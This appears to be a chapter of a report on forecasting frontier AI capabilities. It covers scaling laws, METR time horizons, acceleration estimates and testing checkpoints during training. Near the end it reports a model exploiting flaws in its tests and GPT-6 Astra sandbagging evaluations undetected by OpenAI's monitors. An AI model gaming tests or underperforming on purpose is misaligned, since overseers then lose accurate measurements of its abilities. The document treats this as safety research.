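### Borrowing other developers' models

Training small models at a range of sizes is too expensive for most researchers outside the large companies to do often. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) instead used 77 existing models from 21 families. A family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer trained in a similar way.

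Compute alone is a poor guide across families because some developers use it much more efficiently. So Ruan and colleagues looked for patterns in the models' scores on standard benchmarks. They used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds a few underlying dimensions along which many scores vary together. Three dimensions accounted for about 97% of the variation between models, and the first, which resembles general ability, accounted for nearly 80% by itself. Their scaling law has two parts:

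S = θ log C + ν

logit(score) = w·S + u

S is a model's position on the three dimensions. The constants θ and ν differ between families and describe how efficiently each family turns compute into ability. The weights w and the constant u are the same for every family but differ from task to task. The logit function straightens an S-shaped curve so that researchers can fit a line to it.

Ruan and colleagues fitted the law to 47 models trained with no more than 8.4 × 10^22 FLOPs and tested it on 30 larger ones. They registered their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models. The newer models included Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with about 450 times the compute limit for the original 47, and the predictions held up well. Using models weaker than GPT-3.5, they also accurately predicted GPT-4's performance on two sets of agent tasks, in which a model takes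 many actions in a row.

These results are only partly a forecast, because predicting GPT-4's performance as an agent required its own scores on simpler benchmarks, which can't be measured before the model exists. For a planned model, the developer would first have to predict S from compute, which adds another source of error. The method is probably most useful just after training, when a developer has the simpler benchmark scores and must decide whether to pay for a more expensive test.

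### Sudden gains

On some tasks, models score no better than chance over a wide range of sizes and then improve quickly. Researchers call such abilities emergent, and they disagree about how sudden the change really is.

Some researchers attribute apparent jumps in capability to the scoring. Suppose a model must get 20 tokens in a row right to earn any credit, and its chance of getting each one right rises steadily. At 80% per token it succeeds about 1% of the time, at 90% about 12%, and at 95% about 36%. The score appears to jump even though the underlying skill improved smoothly. Ruan and colleagues suggest a second explanation, that early studies had too few models. With only five models spread over several orders of magnitude of compute, a steep but smooth curve looks like a sudden jump. Using dozens of models, they could see the smooth curve on four tasks that earlier researchers had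 labelled emergent, and could often predict where the rise would come.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that the choice of score does not fully explain sudden improvement. They still saw it on two well-known benchmarks when they used a continuous score, the probability that models gave to the right answer. They also point out that people sometimes care about the all-or-nothing score. This is surely true of many dangers. A cyberattack that gets nineteen of its twenty steps right may achieve nothing, so attacks can suddenly start to succeed even if the model's skill improves gradually. A developer can make use of that gradual improvement only if its tests measure the individual steps.

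Snell and colleagues then tried to predict when a score would leave chance level, using only models that had not got there yet. If researchers fine-tune a model on examples of a task, it starts to improve at a weaker overall level than it would otherwise. More examples move that point further back. The researchers fine-tuned small models on different amounts of data and fitted the curve

L*(n) = p(log n)^q + r

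where L* is the pre-training loss at which the score starts to rise, n is the number of fine-tuning examples, and p, q and r are constants. They then reduced n to the handful of examples that fit in an ordinary prompt, which gives the point at which a model should start to improve without fine-tuning.

The predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true value on all four benchmarks tested, but the method could not predict the results of much larger runs. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, it worked for runs using up to 4.3 times the compute of the smaller runs, and on grade-school maths problems up to 3.9 times. On the other two benchmarks, the limits were 2.3 and 1.9 times.

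Snell and colleagues also tried APPS, a difficult programming benchmark on which the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of problems. They predicted that models trained in the same way would begin to improve at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but they had no larger model of that kind to test the prediction. Another problem is that a developer applying the method to a dangerous skill would need a dataset of examples to fine-tune on. They also expect fine-tuning to be less effective for agents, which have to combine many skills.

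### Why forecasts of particular skills miss

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from experiments by Gadre and colleagues and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the other 28, performance fell with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, was very noisy or showed no trend.

The same experiments produced both this result and a forecast accurate to one point because the forecast was for an average over 17 selected tasks. Gadre and colleagues chose tasks on which at least one small model already scored ten points above chance. That is sensible for studying scaling, but a safety team can't choose which dangers to evaluate by how predictable they are.

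The 39% figure shows that a developer should demonstrate that a particular skill scales predictably before relying on a forecast of it. It does not estimate how often a frontier developer's forecast would succeed, because the models had at most 6.9 billion parameters and the tasks were ordinary benchmarks. Lourie, Hu and Cho also accept that better techniques may overcome some of the difficulties.

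Benchmark accuracy is hard to predict partly because of how benchmarks score answers. A multiple-choice test usually counts only the option the model considers most likely. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 30%. It scores a point if the three wrong options share the remainder evenly, but nothing if one of them gets 40%. The loss on the right answer is the same in both cases. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes the weakened link between loss and accuracy to this kind of scoring, according to the summary in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026).

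One paper tries to replace loss with other measurements, such as top-three accuracy. In one test, it extrapolated from the early part of a 7-billion-parameter model's training to forecast later scores. On ARC-Challenge, the new measurements had a typical error of about 2 percentage points, against 13 for an exponential curve based on loss. On ARC-Easy, their error was about 5 points, against 0.1 for the loss-based curve. No single measurement seems to work best in every case, and a developer may not know which one to trust until after the run.

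Noise causes other forecasting errors. Bhagia and colleagues measured how much a small model's loss on each task varied over its last ten checkpoints. Their predictions tended to be worse for tasks with more variation, with a correlation of 0.82. A developer can measure this variation before making a forecast and, if it is large, widen the margin of error or drop the task.

A change in training data can also make an old forecast misleading. Models with the same loss tend to have the same skills if they learned from the same data, but this is much less true if their data differed. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two large text collections, C4 and RedPajama. On a conversational question-answering test, RedPajama looked better when they measured loss on C4's web text, but C4 looked better when they measured it on computer code. Small differences in the test matter too. Performance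 on one commonsense benchmark followed a clean trend in one study but rose and fell in another, which gave models fewer answer choices and differed in other ways.

Developers change their data mix all the time, often to improve a particular skill. Meta's forecast remained accurate despite such a change between Llama 2 and Llama 3, so a new mix doesn't always invalidate a forecast. These changes are most worrying when the new data bears directly on a dangerous skill, such as when a company adds a lot of biology papers or security code.

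### Reinforcement learning and longer running time

In 2023, predicting how well a pre-trained model would perform came close to predicting how well the finished product would. OpenAI found that GPT-4 did about equally well on multiple-choice exams before and after post-training. Reinforcement learning has since become a major source of new abilities. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that OpenAI increased the compute it used for this step more than tenfold from its o1 reasoning model to the next, o3.

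Khatri and colleagues proposed a scaling law for this stage of training:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the share of problems the model solves after reinforcement learning with compute C, and R₀ is the share it solved at the start. A is the ceiling that R(C) approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply R(C) rises.

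Researchers fitted a curve to a model's results from the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a training run and extended it to 100,000, and the later results closely matched the prediction. For a larger model, they extended the curve from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours. They measured results on held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems, which is the easiest case for a forecast.

The forecast also holds only for the training recipe used in the small runs. In the paper's experiments, just using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%, and some methods that looked better in short runs were worse in long ones. Developers generally try to improve their recipe between the small runs and the large one, so the final model may be much more capable than they forecast.

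Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested forecasts on skills outside the training data. They trained one model on maths problems and another on maths and code, fitted curves to the first 200 steps, and then continued training to step 350, by which point each run had used nearly twice as much compute. Forecasts were reliable for maths scores but much more brittle for coding and planning. The two runs also followed different kinds of curve, with one improving at a steady rate for each doubling of compute and the other levelling off.

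It is also hard to predict which other skills will improve. Cheng and colleagues gave two different base models the same maths training, and on many tasks outside maths, one model improved and the other got worse. This is a problem for safety forecasts, because a company training a model in maths or programming wants to know how the model's hacking or biology skills will change.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that a model's pre-training loss predicts its performance after reinforcement learning well, with correlations between −0.93 and −0.99. The correlation was strongest in runs with the most reinforcement learning. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that the best model size and training settings follow power laws in compute. These laws help developers plan a run but do not predict which skills the model will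 gain. *Predictable GRPO* (2026), which models the training curves of one popular algorithm, describes current practice as a "perpetual trial-and-error mode".

Even a perfect forecast of the trained model's performance would not cover what people can get it to do with more time. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. A success rate of 0.1% per attempt therefore gives about a 63% chance of at least one success in a thousand attempts. An attacker who can check the results automatically may be willing to make that many attempts.

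A developer cannot calculate this many-attempt score from the single-attempt average, because the average doesn't show how success is spread across problems, and with many attempts the score depends mostly on the hardest ones. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, maths training raised one model's single-attempt score on a task called BoxNet from 3.8% to 9.9%, and its score with 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. On a maths competition, the same model's single-attempt score rose but its 1,024-attempt score fell.

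Ruan and colleagues predicted the gains from two simple techniques, letting a model reason step by step and taking the most common of several answers. But these techniques use only a modest amount of running time. Most of the runs in Khatri and colleagues' study limited a model to about 14,000 tokens for its reasoning and answer, so their results are weak evidence about agents that work on a task for hours.

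### Deciding which runs need full tests

Forecasts are easier to compare on a schedule when their range is given in months. If compute grows tenfold a year, as in the trigger calculations, a forecast for a run with k times the compute of the smaller runs has a range of 12 × log10(k) months.

| What researchers forecast | Reach in compute | Equivalent in months |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's loss | 10,000x | 48 |
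| Llama 3's ARC-Challenge score | 3,800x | 43 |
| GPT-4's score on most HumanEval problems | 1,000x | 36 |
| Average error over 17 tasks (Gadre and colleagues) | 20x | 16 |
| Start of a sudden gain (Snell and colleagues) | 1.9x to 4.3x | 3 to 8 |
| Maths after reinforcement learning (Khatri and colleagues) | 2x to 2.8x | 4 to 5 |

The comparison is rough, partly because some researchers count only the largest of their small runs and others count all of them together, but the pattern is fairly clear. Developers can predict loss, and skills that small models already have, years ahead. For a skill that has yet to appear, or one that comes from reinforcement learning, they can predict about as far ahead as the next round of testing under Anthropic's old 4x rule.

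Such predictions are good enough to help developers decide which planned runs need a full assessment. The Frontier Model Forum says some developers exempt runs below a compute threshold, unless the model is specialised in an area such as biological sequences. Developers usually also exempt models they expect to score well below the frontier on broad benchmarks. This second exemption is a reasonable use of scaling laws, which predict broad averages best. The developer should still run a few quick tests on the finished model, particularly if the plan includes new data or much more reinforcement learning.

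For larger runs, a forecast is better used to add tests than to remove them. A developer that wrongly expects no dangerous skill may discover one just before launch with no safeguards ready, while one that wrongly expects a dangerous skill loses some testers' time. A cautious rule would be to book full testing whenever the forecast's plausible range reaches the alert threshold. In the worked example, a central forecast of 78% would be below an alert threshold of 80%, but with an error of up to nine points the result could be as high as 87%, so the developer should book the tests.

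A forecast can also prompt a developer to build safeguards in advance, which reduces the safety buffer it needs. If tests are three months apart, ability doubles every four months and safeguards take three months to install, having the safeguards ready when the alert goes off cuts the buffer factor from 2.8 to 1.7.

Forecasts can also expose bad tests. The Frontier Model Forum notes that an unexpectedly low score may point to a faulty test or to sandbagging, and staff need a forecast to recognize such a score. The forecast itself may also be wrong, as GPT-4's weak results on easy problems showed, but staff should investigate the mismatch in either case.

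These forecasting methods work better if developers record their predictions before training and compare them with the results afterwards. OpenAI said in 2023 that it planned to register predictions for a range of capabilities before its large runs, and hoped that others would do the same. A developer that did this for several models would know how large its errors usually are and could set its margins accordingly. For skills on which every small model scores zero, it would still have to rely on trends across successive models, expert judgement and tests on checkpoints from the run itself.

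## Forecasting future models from trends and expert judgement

Scaling laws work when a developer trains small models with the same recipe as the large one. For a model that is a year away, the recipe may not exist yet, and outside evaluators rarely see it. Forecasters can instead plot what past models could do against their release dates and extend the trend. They don't need to know how much of the progress came from compute, data or reinforcement learning, but they must assume that these sources together will keep producing gains at about the same pace. That is a big assumption because the industry changes its methods often.

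### Time horizons

The best-known trend of this kind comes from METR, whose researchers introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on a set of tasks and gave the same tasks to models. METR then fits an S-shaped curve to each model's successes and failures, which one can write as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

P(t) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. According to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. These figures imply a β of about 0.8 and a success rate of a little over a quarter on an eight-hour task.

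The curve doesn't show how much results vary between tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and software can score them automatically. A model makes six attempts at each task, or about 1,000 in total. Running them should take a day, but broken tasks and checks for cheating usually extend this to at least one or two weeks.

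Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially since 2019, but the estimated doubling time depends on which years the forecaster includes. METR (2026) estimated about 196 days for the whole period. For models since 2023, METR's fit gave 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. This doubling time is about 110 days, or tenfold growth a year. It falls inside the earlier confidence interval, so it isn't clear evidence that growth has sped up again.

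The time horizon of any one model is much less certain than the trend. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The estimate is imprecise because only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take. A systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, because an error that lengthens every task equally raises all the horizons together. The doubling time would change if METR had timed stronger people on its harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test whether it had.

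The difficulty of multiplying the time horizon by a given factor also depends on the starting point. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-examined 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for them. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Forecasts about week-long tasks should probably give little weight to growth from 3 to 30 minutes.

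### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

A single set of tasks covers few skills and eventually gets too easy. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, using a statistical method called item response theory. In a common version, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty gets the question right half the time. The method estimates abilities and difficulties together, so models need not all take the same tests. If one model took only old benchmarks and another only new ones, models that took both can link them. An index can therefore keep going after individual benchmarks saturate, provided that somebody keeps adding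 harder ones.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used this index, METR's time horizons and two other measures to test whether progress had sped up. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data and checked how well each predicted the performance of later models, mainly over the following six months. On three of the four measures, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best forecast. Reasoning models jumped ahead of the others and then improved two to three times as fast.

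The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It tested models on machine learning problems with no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code. Epoch AI notes that the three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and maths, where reinforcement learning is easiest to apply because software can check the answers. They are therefore weak evidence that progress in skills such as planning a biology experiment has sped up by the same amount.

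### Anthropic's acceleration check

Anthropic began using such an index in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview. Its threshold for automated AI research then stood at two years of progress compressed into one, so it needed a measure of pace. It proceeded as follows:

1. It combined Epoch AI's public data with its own results, covering about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, to give each model a score called the Anthropic ECI, or AECI.
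2. It took the best-scoring configuration of each Claude model and dropped any model that did not beat all its predecessors.
3. It chose a breakpoint and fitted one straight line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it.
4. It divided the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 means that progress is twice as fast as before.
5. It repeated the calculation with a breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview.

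The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. The range is probably so wide because, with the latest breakpoint, the second line starts just one model before Mythos Preview, so its slope depends almost entirely on two scores.

Anthropic tried removing groups of benchmarks and models, and refitted the index 100 times on random samples of the benchmarks to get error bars. It also repeated the analysis at each past release date with only the data available then. This is a good check, since a method that finds a break at every new model would be useless as an alarm. Anthropic worried most about its choice of benchmarks, because a different reasonable selection could raise or lower the score. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview, which made the model's position on the scale imprecise.

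Anthropic accepted that the trend had bent upward but concluded that AI had not caused a doubling. Its most direct evidence came from interviews with the researchers behind the main advances, who had made them without much help from AI. Anthropic shared the details only with some external reviewers, so other outsiders can't check this. It also followed up early reports that Mythos Preview had made major discoveries alone, and found that the model's contributions were real but smaller than they first seemed.

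Anthropic added that a bend in the line ending at Mythos Preview reflects help from earlier, weaker models and can't show how much Mythos Preview will speed up its successors. That is a fair defence of the conclusion, but it also limits the index as an early warning, because the line bends only after faster research has already produced a stronger model.

In a survey, Anthropic's technical staff put the productivity boost from Mythos Preview at around fourfold on average. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would need a boost roughly ten times larger, because researchers also need compute to test their ideas.

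Cotra later arrived at a much lower requirement. If training compute and better algorithms contribute equally to progress, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty. She assumes that finding better algorithms depends equally on labour and compute for experiments, so labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. She raises this to about ten because good ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally reported a twelvefold boost by the autumn, which is enough on Cotra's estimate but far too little on Anthropic's from April. The difference between the estimates depends largely on how much a shortage of compute holds researchers back, and outsiders have little data on this.

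### From one jump to a faster trend

Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model released shortly after Mythos Preview, about one point above the old AECI trend, within the margin of error. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the trend, which rose by 13.6 points a year, so it had arrived about five months early. The method excluded Opus 4.7 because it did not beat Mythos Preview, so Opus 4.7's near-trend score could not lower the ratio.

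Later results suggested that AI research was accelerating. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites estimates of at least 1.5x in one of Anthropic's autumn system cards and about 1.7x in another. In a public report in August, Anthropic had described its research as significantly faster but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR used the private version of that report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was technically correct, but it gave readers little idea how close this figure was to 2.

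METR staff then spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic for the investigation that Cotra drew on, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They estimated that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analytical choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave an estimate of 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

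The 80% figure depends on evidence that Anthropic redacted, so readers can't check the judgement about what caused the slope, though they can check the slope's arithmetic. METR described much of the redacted evidence as open to several interpretations.

How often a developer should test depends partly on whether Mythos Preview was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. If it was a jump, the developer can reassess the new model and then keep the old interval between tests, but a lasting acceleration requires a shorter one. Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone could fit a single jump, but that the unreleased ones in METR's data rule this out. Another LessWrong user, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fitted quite well. Both readings include some acceleration, so developers should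 test more often.

### How past forecasts turned out

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested six forecasting methods on 38 existing models. They then used release dates to predict a model's Elo rating, which is based on people's votes for the better of two chatbots, and used that rating to predict its scores on agent benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs for a model to fix, they predicted that at the beginning of 2026 the best agents would score 87% and general-purpose agents with little elicitation would score 54%.

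The best agents scored about 64% in spring 2025, shortly after the forecast. Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 81% that November, so the upper forecast for the turn of the year was about six points too high. Pimpale and colleagues had worried that their forecast would be too low, because their method ignored gains from longer running time. An error of about six points is a good result for a forecast made almost a year ahead, and small enough that the forecast could have been used to plan staffing.

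The lower forecast is harder to check because developers mostly publish results from well-tuned agents. The two predictions differ by 33 points, almost twice the improvement in the best score over the rest of that year, so a forecast that doesn't specify how much elicitation it assumes is of little use to a safety team.

AI 2027, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, was more aggressive. It predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of that August, but a commenter in the thread by tdo pointed out that the best score at that time was 75%. Yet Mowshowitz considers METR's finding about research speed to be several months ahead of the scenario's timeline.

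Expert judgement can account for factors that a fitted line leaves out, such as a new training method. Google DeepMind included expert forecasts in its 2024 paper on dangerous-capability evaluations, and individual researchers have published forecasts precise enough to score. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40 (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and by March Cotra thought her forecast was much too conservative. In November, METR reported a time horizon of a working week, or about 40 hours, which is at the upper end of her range.

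Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. He had seen fairly good arguments that time horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5 fell well short. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) concluded that progress had been only somewhat faster than usual. For 2026, he expected AI research to speed up by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3, according to Mowshowitz, but METR's estimate was about 2.

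Greenblatt's 2025 post also gave three doubling times, which can be used to test a simple extrapolation. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours in November 2025, and the table projects that horizon one year ahead.

| Period Greenblatt used | Doubling time | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend | 210 days | 17 hours |
| 2024 | 185 days | 20 hours |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 33 hours |

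The most recent trend came closest to 40 hours, even though it used the least data. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between. Still, a developer relying on the long-run average would have expected less than half the actual ability, and a twofold safety buffer would not have covered the difference.

### OpenAI's planning assumption

A forecast can be useful without giving a date. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (December 2025) reported that scores on capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. In these security puzzles, the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI expected the trend to continue and began planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach the company's High cybersecurity threshold.

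Two scores are a weak basis for a trend. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a specialised coding model, so some of the gain may have come from comparing different kinds of product. Capture-the-flag puzzles are also much easier than the tasks the threshold describes, such as building working attacks on well-defended systems through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI could not have calculated from these scores which model would be the first to cross the threshold.

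If a model might gain 49 points in three months, a developer that waits for the test result before it starts building safeguards will probably be late. A developer that assumes from the outset that the model will reach the High threshold can use the test to check preparations already under way. OpenAI announced work on monitoring, outside attempts to break its defences, and a programme to give vetted defenders access to stronger abilities. Nine months later, OpenAI said Astra had met the higher Critical threshold.

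A standing assumption like this can also make a company complacent. If staff treat every model as High, they have less reason to measure how far above the threshold each one is. The assumption works best when testers shift their effort to the next threshold.

### Saturation, jumps and feedback

Tests saturate fastest in the areas where models are improving most. Anthropic ran 35 challenges from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark that Pimpale and colleagues had used for their forecasts, and Mythos Preview solved each one on all ten attempts. Anthropic concluded that Cybench was no longer informative enough about frontier models.

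Cheating creates a similar problem. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which exploited flaws in the tests more often than any other public model METR had run with the same software. Counting those attempts as failures gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, discarding them gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. It used other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond its rivals. That was reasonable, but forecasters are least able to detect a break in a trend when they use the trend to replace the measurement that should have tested it.

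METR has responded by building longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that, in its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress on tasks that software can check therefore doesn't automatically carry over to work that needs judgement.

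Naam (2026) makes a broader version of this objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At an 80% success rate, he finds that horizons extrapolated from capability indices are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is a good reason to distrust forecasts that AI will soon replace whole research teams. It is less reassuring about hacking, because an attacker can usually tell whether an attack worked and try again if it failed.

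The shortage of data points is harder to fix. Anthropic's trend before Mythos Preview used only eight models, and a year of new releases may add just a few more. Forecasters can at least show how much the trend depends on each model. Epoch AI drops observations in turn and reports every curve that comes out best in at least 5% of the reruns, which gives readers a range of plausible trends.

A developer can still forecast from trends when capabilities jump abruptly, and can allow for the jumps by basing its safety buffer on the largest jump between past models instead of the average one. The measured time horizon rose from about five hours to twelve between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months apart. At a doubling time of 129 days, that rise should have taken more than five months. But the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true jump may have been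 much smaller or larger.

The most serious objection to long-range forecasts is that AI is now speeding up the research that produces the next models, while extrapolating a fitted line assumes a constant pace. Suppose horizons double every 3.6 months and the pace then doubles without anyone noticing. After three months, the forecast is too low by a factor of about 1.8, which a generous buffer can absorb. After a year, it is too low by a factor of ten. Refitting the trend after each new model, including unreleased ones, keeps the error closer to a factor of 1.8. Outside forecasters usually have to wait for the public release, so their trend lines can be months behind what the developer knows.

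## Testing during training and before staff use

Once a training run is under way, a developer can test the unfinished model directly instead of relying on trends alone. These tests are cruder than the ones for a finished model, and their results are easy to misread. But the developer gets the results while it can still change the training, or at least keep the model away from staff and internal systems.

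### What testers can measure on a checkpoint

Tracking loss takes almost no extra effort because the training software already calculates it. Tracking it separately on specialist text is useful because a model can improve unusually fast in one field while its overall loss stays exactly on forecast.

Automated benchmarks take a little more work with a freshly pre-trained model because it doesn't follow instructions. Testers either put a few solved examples in the prompt and let the model continue the pattern, or compare the probabilities it assigns to each possible answer. These methods work reasonably well for multiple-choice questions but badly for agent tasks, since a model that hasn't learned to use tools tends to lose track of the task within a few steps.

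A checkpoint can have much of a skill and still score close to zero on a long task, so testers also give partial credit. If a practice cyberattack has ten steps and a model completes each one with probability p, regardless of how the earlier steps went, it finishes the whole attack with probability p^10.

| Chance of completing each step | Chance of finishing all ten | Average steps before the first failure |
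|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% | 1.5 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 2.3 |
| 80% | 10.7% | 3.6 |
| 90% | 34.9% | 5.9 |

Raising a model's success rate on each step from 60% to 70% adds about two percentage points to its whole-task score, but it increases the average number of steps the model completes by half. Counting steps requires someone to define them in advance, and a model that finds a different route may get no credit for it.

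Partial credit also helps testers avoid reading too much into a score of zero. A checkpoint that completes each step of a ten-step task 60% of the time has about a 74% chance of never finishing the task in 50 attempts. If a model fails all n attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence), because (1 − 3/n)^n is roughly 0.05. Fifty failures therefore rule out only success rates above 6%, and an attacker who can try a hundred times would very likely succeed at least once at that rate.

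Testers can also briefly fine-tune a copy of the checkpoint to make it follow instructions well enough to take the test, or to see how close it is to a skill it doesn't yet show. Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuned models start improving at a task earlier than they otherwise would, so a checkpoint that improves quickly after a few examples may soon manage without them. But fine-tuning can teach the skill as well as reveal it. A sensible control is to use the same examples to fine-tune an older model that the developer has already assessed. If the older model gains just as much, the improvement probably came mostly from the examples.

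### Why checkpoint scores are noisy or too low

A score from n questions has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share the model gets right. With 200 questions and a score of 50%, that is about 3.5 points. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is 5 points, so one checkpoint has to beat another by about 10 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Giving both checkpoints the same questions reduces the noise somewhat. Averaging over neighbouring checkpoints also helps, partly because it smooths out the variation that Bhagia and colleagues measured.

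Adding test questions makes a mid-training checkpoint's score less noisy, but the score can still be too low. Developers usually lower the learning rate (which controls how far each training step moves the weights) towards the end of pre-training, and loss then falls noticeably. A checkpoint from the middle of the run comes before that drop. Testers can instead copy the checkpoint, train the copy briefly while lowering its learning rate, and test that copy.

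The larger problem is that the new checkpoint hasn't been through post-training yet. A fair comparison is with an older model at the same stage, which also gives a rough forecast of the finished model's score. Suppose the older model scored 40% after pre-training and 70% when finished, and the new one scores 50% after pre-training. On the logit scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), the older model gained 1.25. Adding the same gain to the new model gives a finished score of about 78%. If the developer plans much more reinforcement learning than last time, the actual score will probably be higher.

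### When a score is unexpectedly low

Claude Mythos Preview did well on nearly all of Anthropic's automated tests of knowledge relevant to known biological weapons. The exception was a test of evading DNA suppliers' screening, on which it did worse than two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. Such a result could mean that the model is weaker at the task, but testers should rule out several other explanations before treating it as reassuring.

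A broken test is the easiest cause of a low score to check for, because reading a few dozen transcripts will often reveal a tool that crashed or a grader that rejected correct answers. If the transcripts show refusals, testers can switch to a helpful-only version of the model, which has no refusal training. If the model ran out of time, they can raise the time limit. A low score that appears at one checkpoint and vanishes at the next is probably noise.

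Sandbagging is the hardest explanation for a low score to rule out. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that in adversarial tests the model could deliberately underperform on evaluations without OpenAI's monitors detecting it. OpenAI had pushed the model to evade the monitors, so the tests measured its ability to do this rather than its inclination. Still, when a monitor detects no sandbagging, that is weak evidence that a model tried its best. Fine-tuning gives somewhat better evidence. If a little training on correct answers raises the score far more than it does for comparable models, the model probably had the skill already.

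Low scores deserve this suspicion because a developer has little commercial reason to investigate results that let work continue. Developers check alarming results several times, since those delay a launch.

### Leading indicators and dashboards

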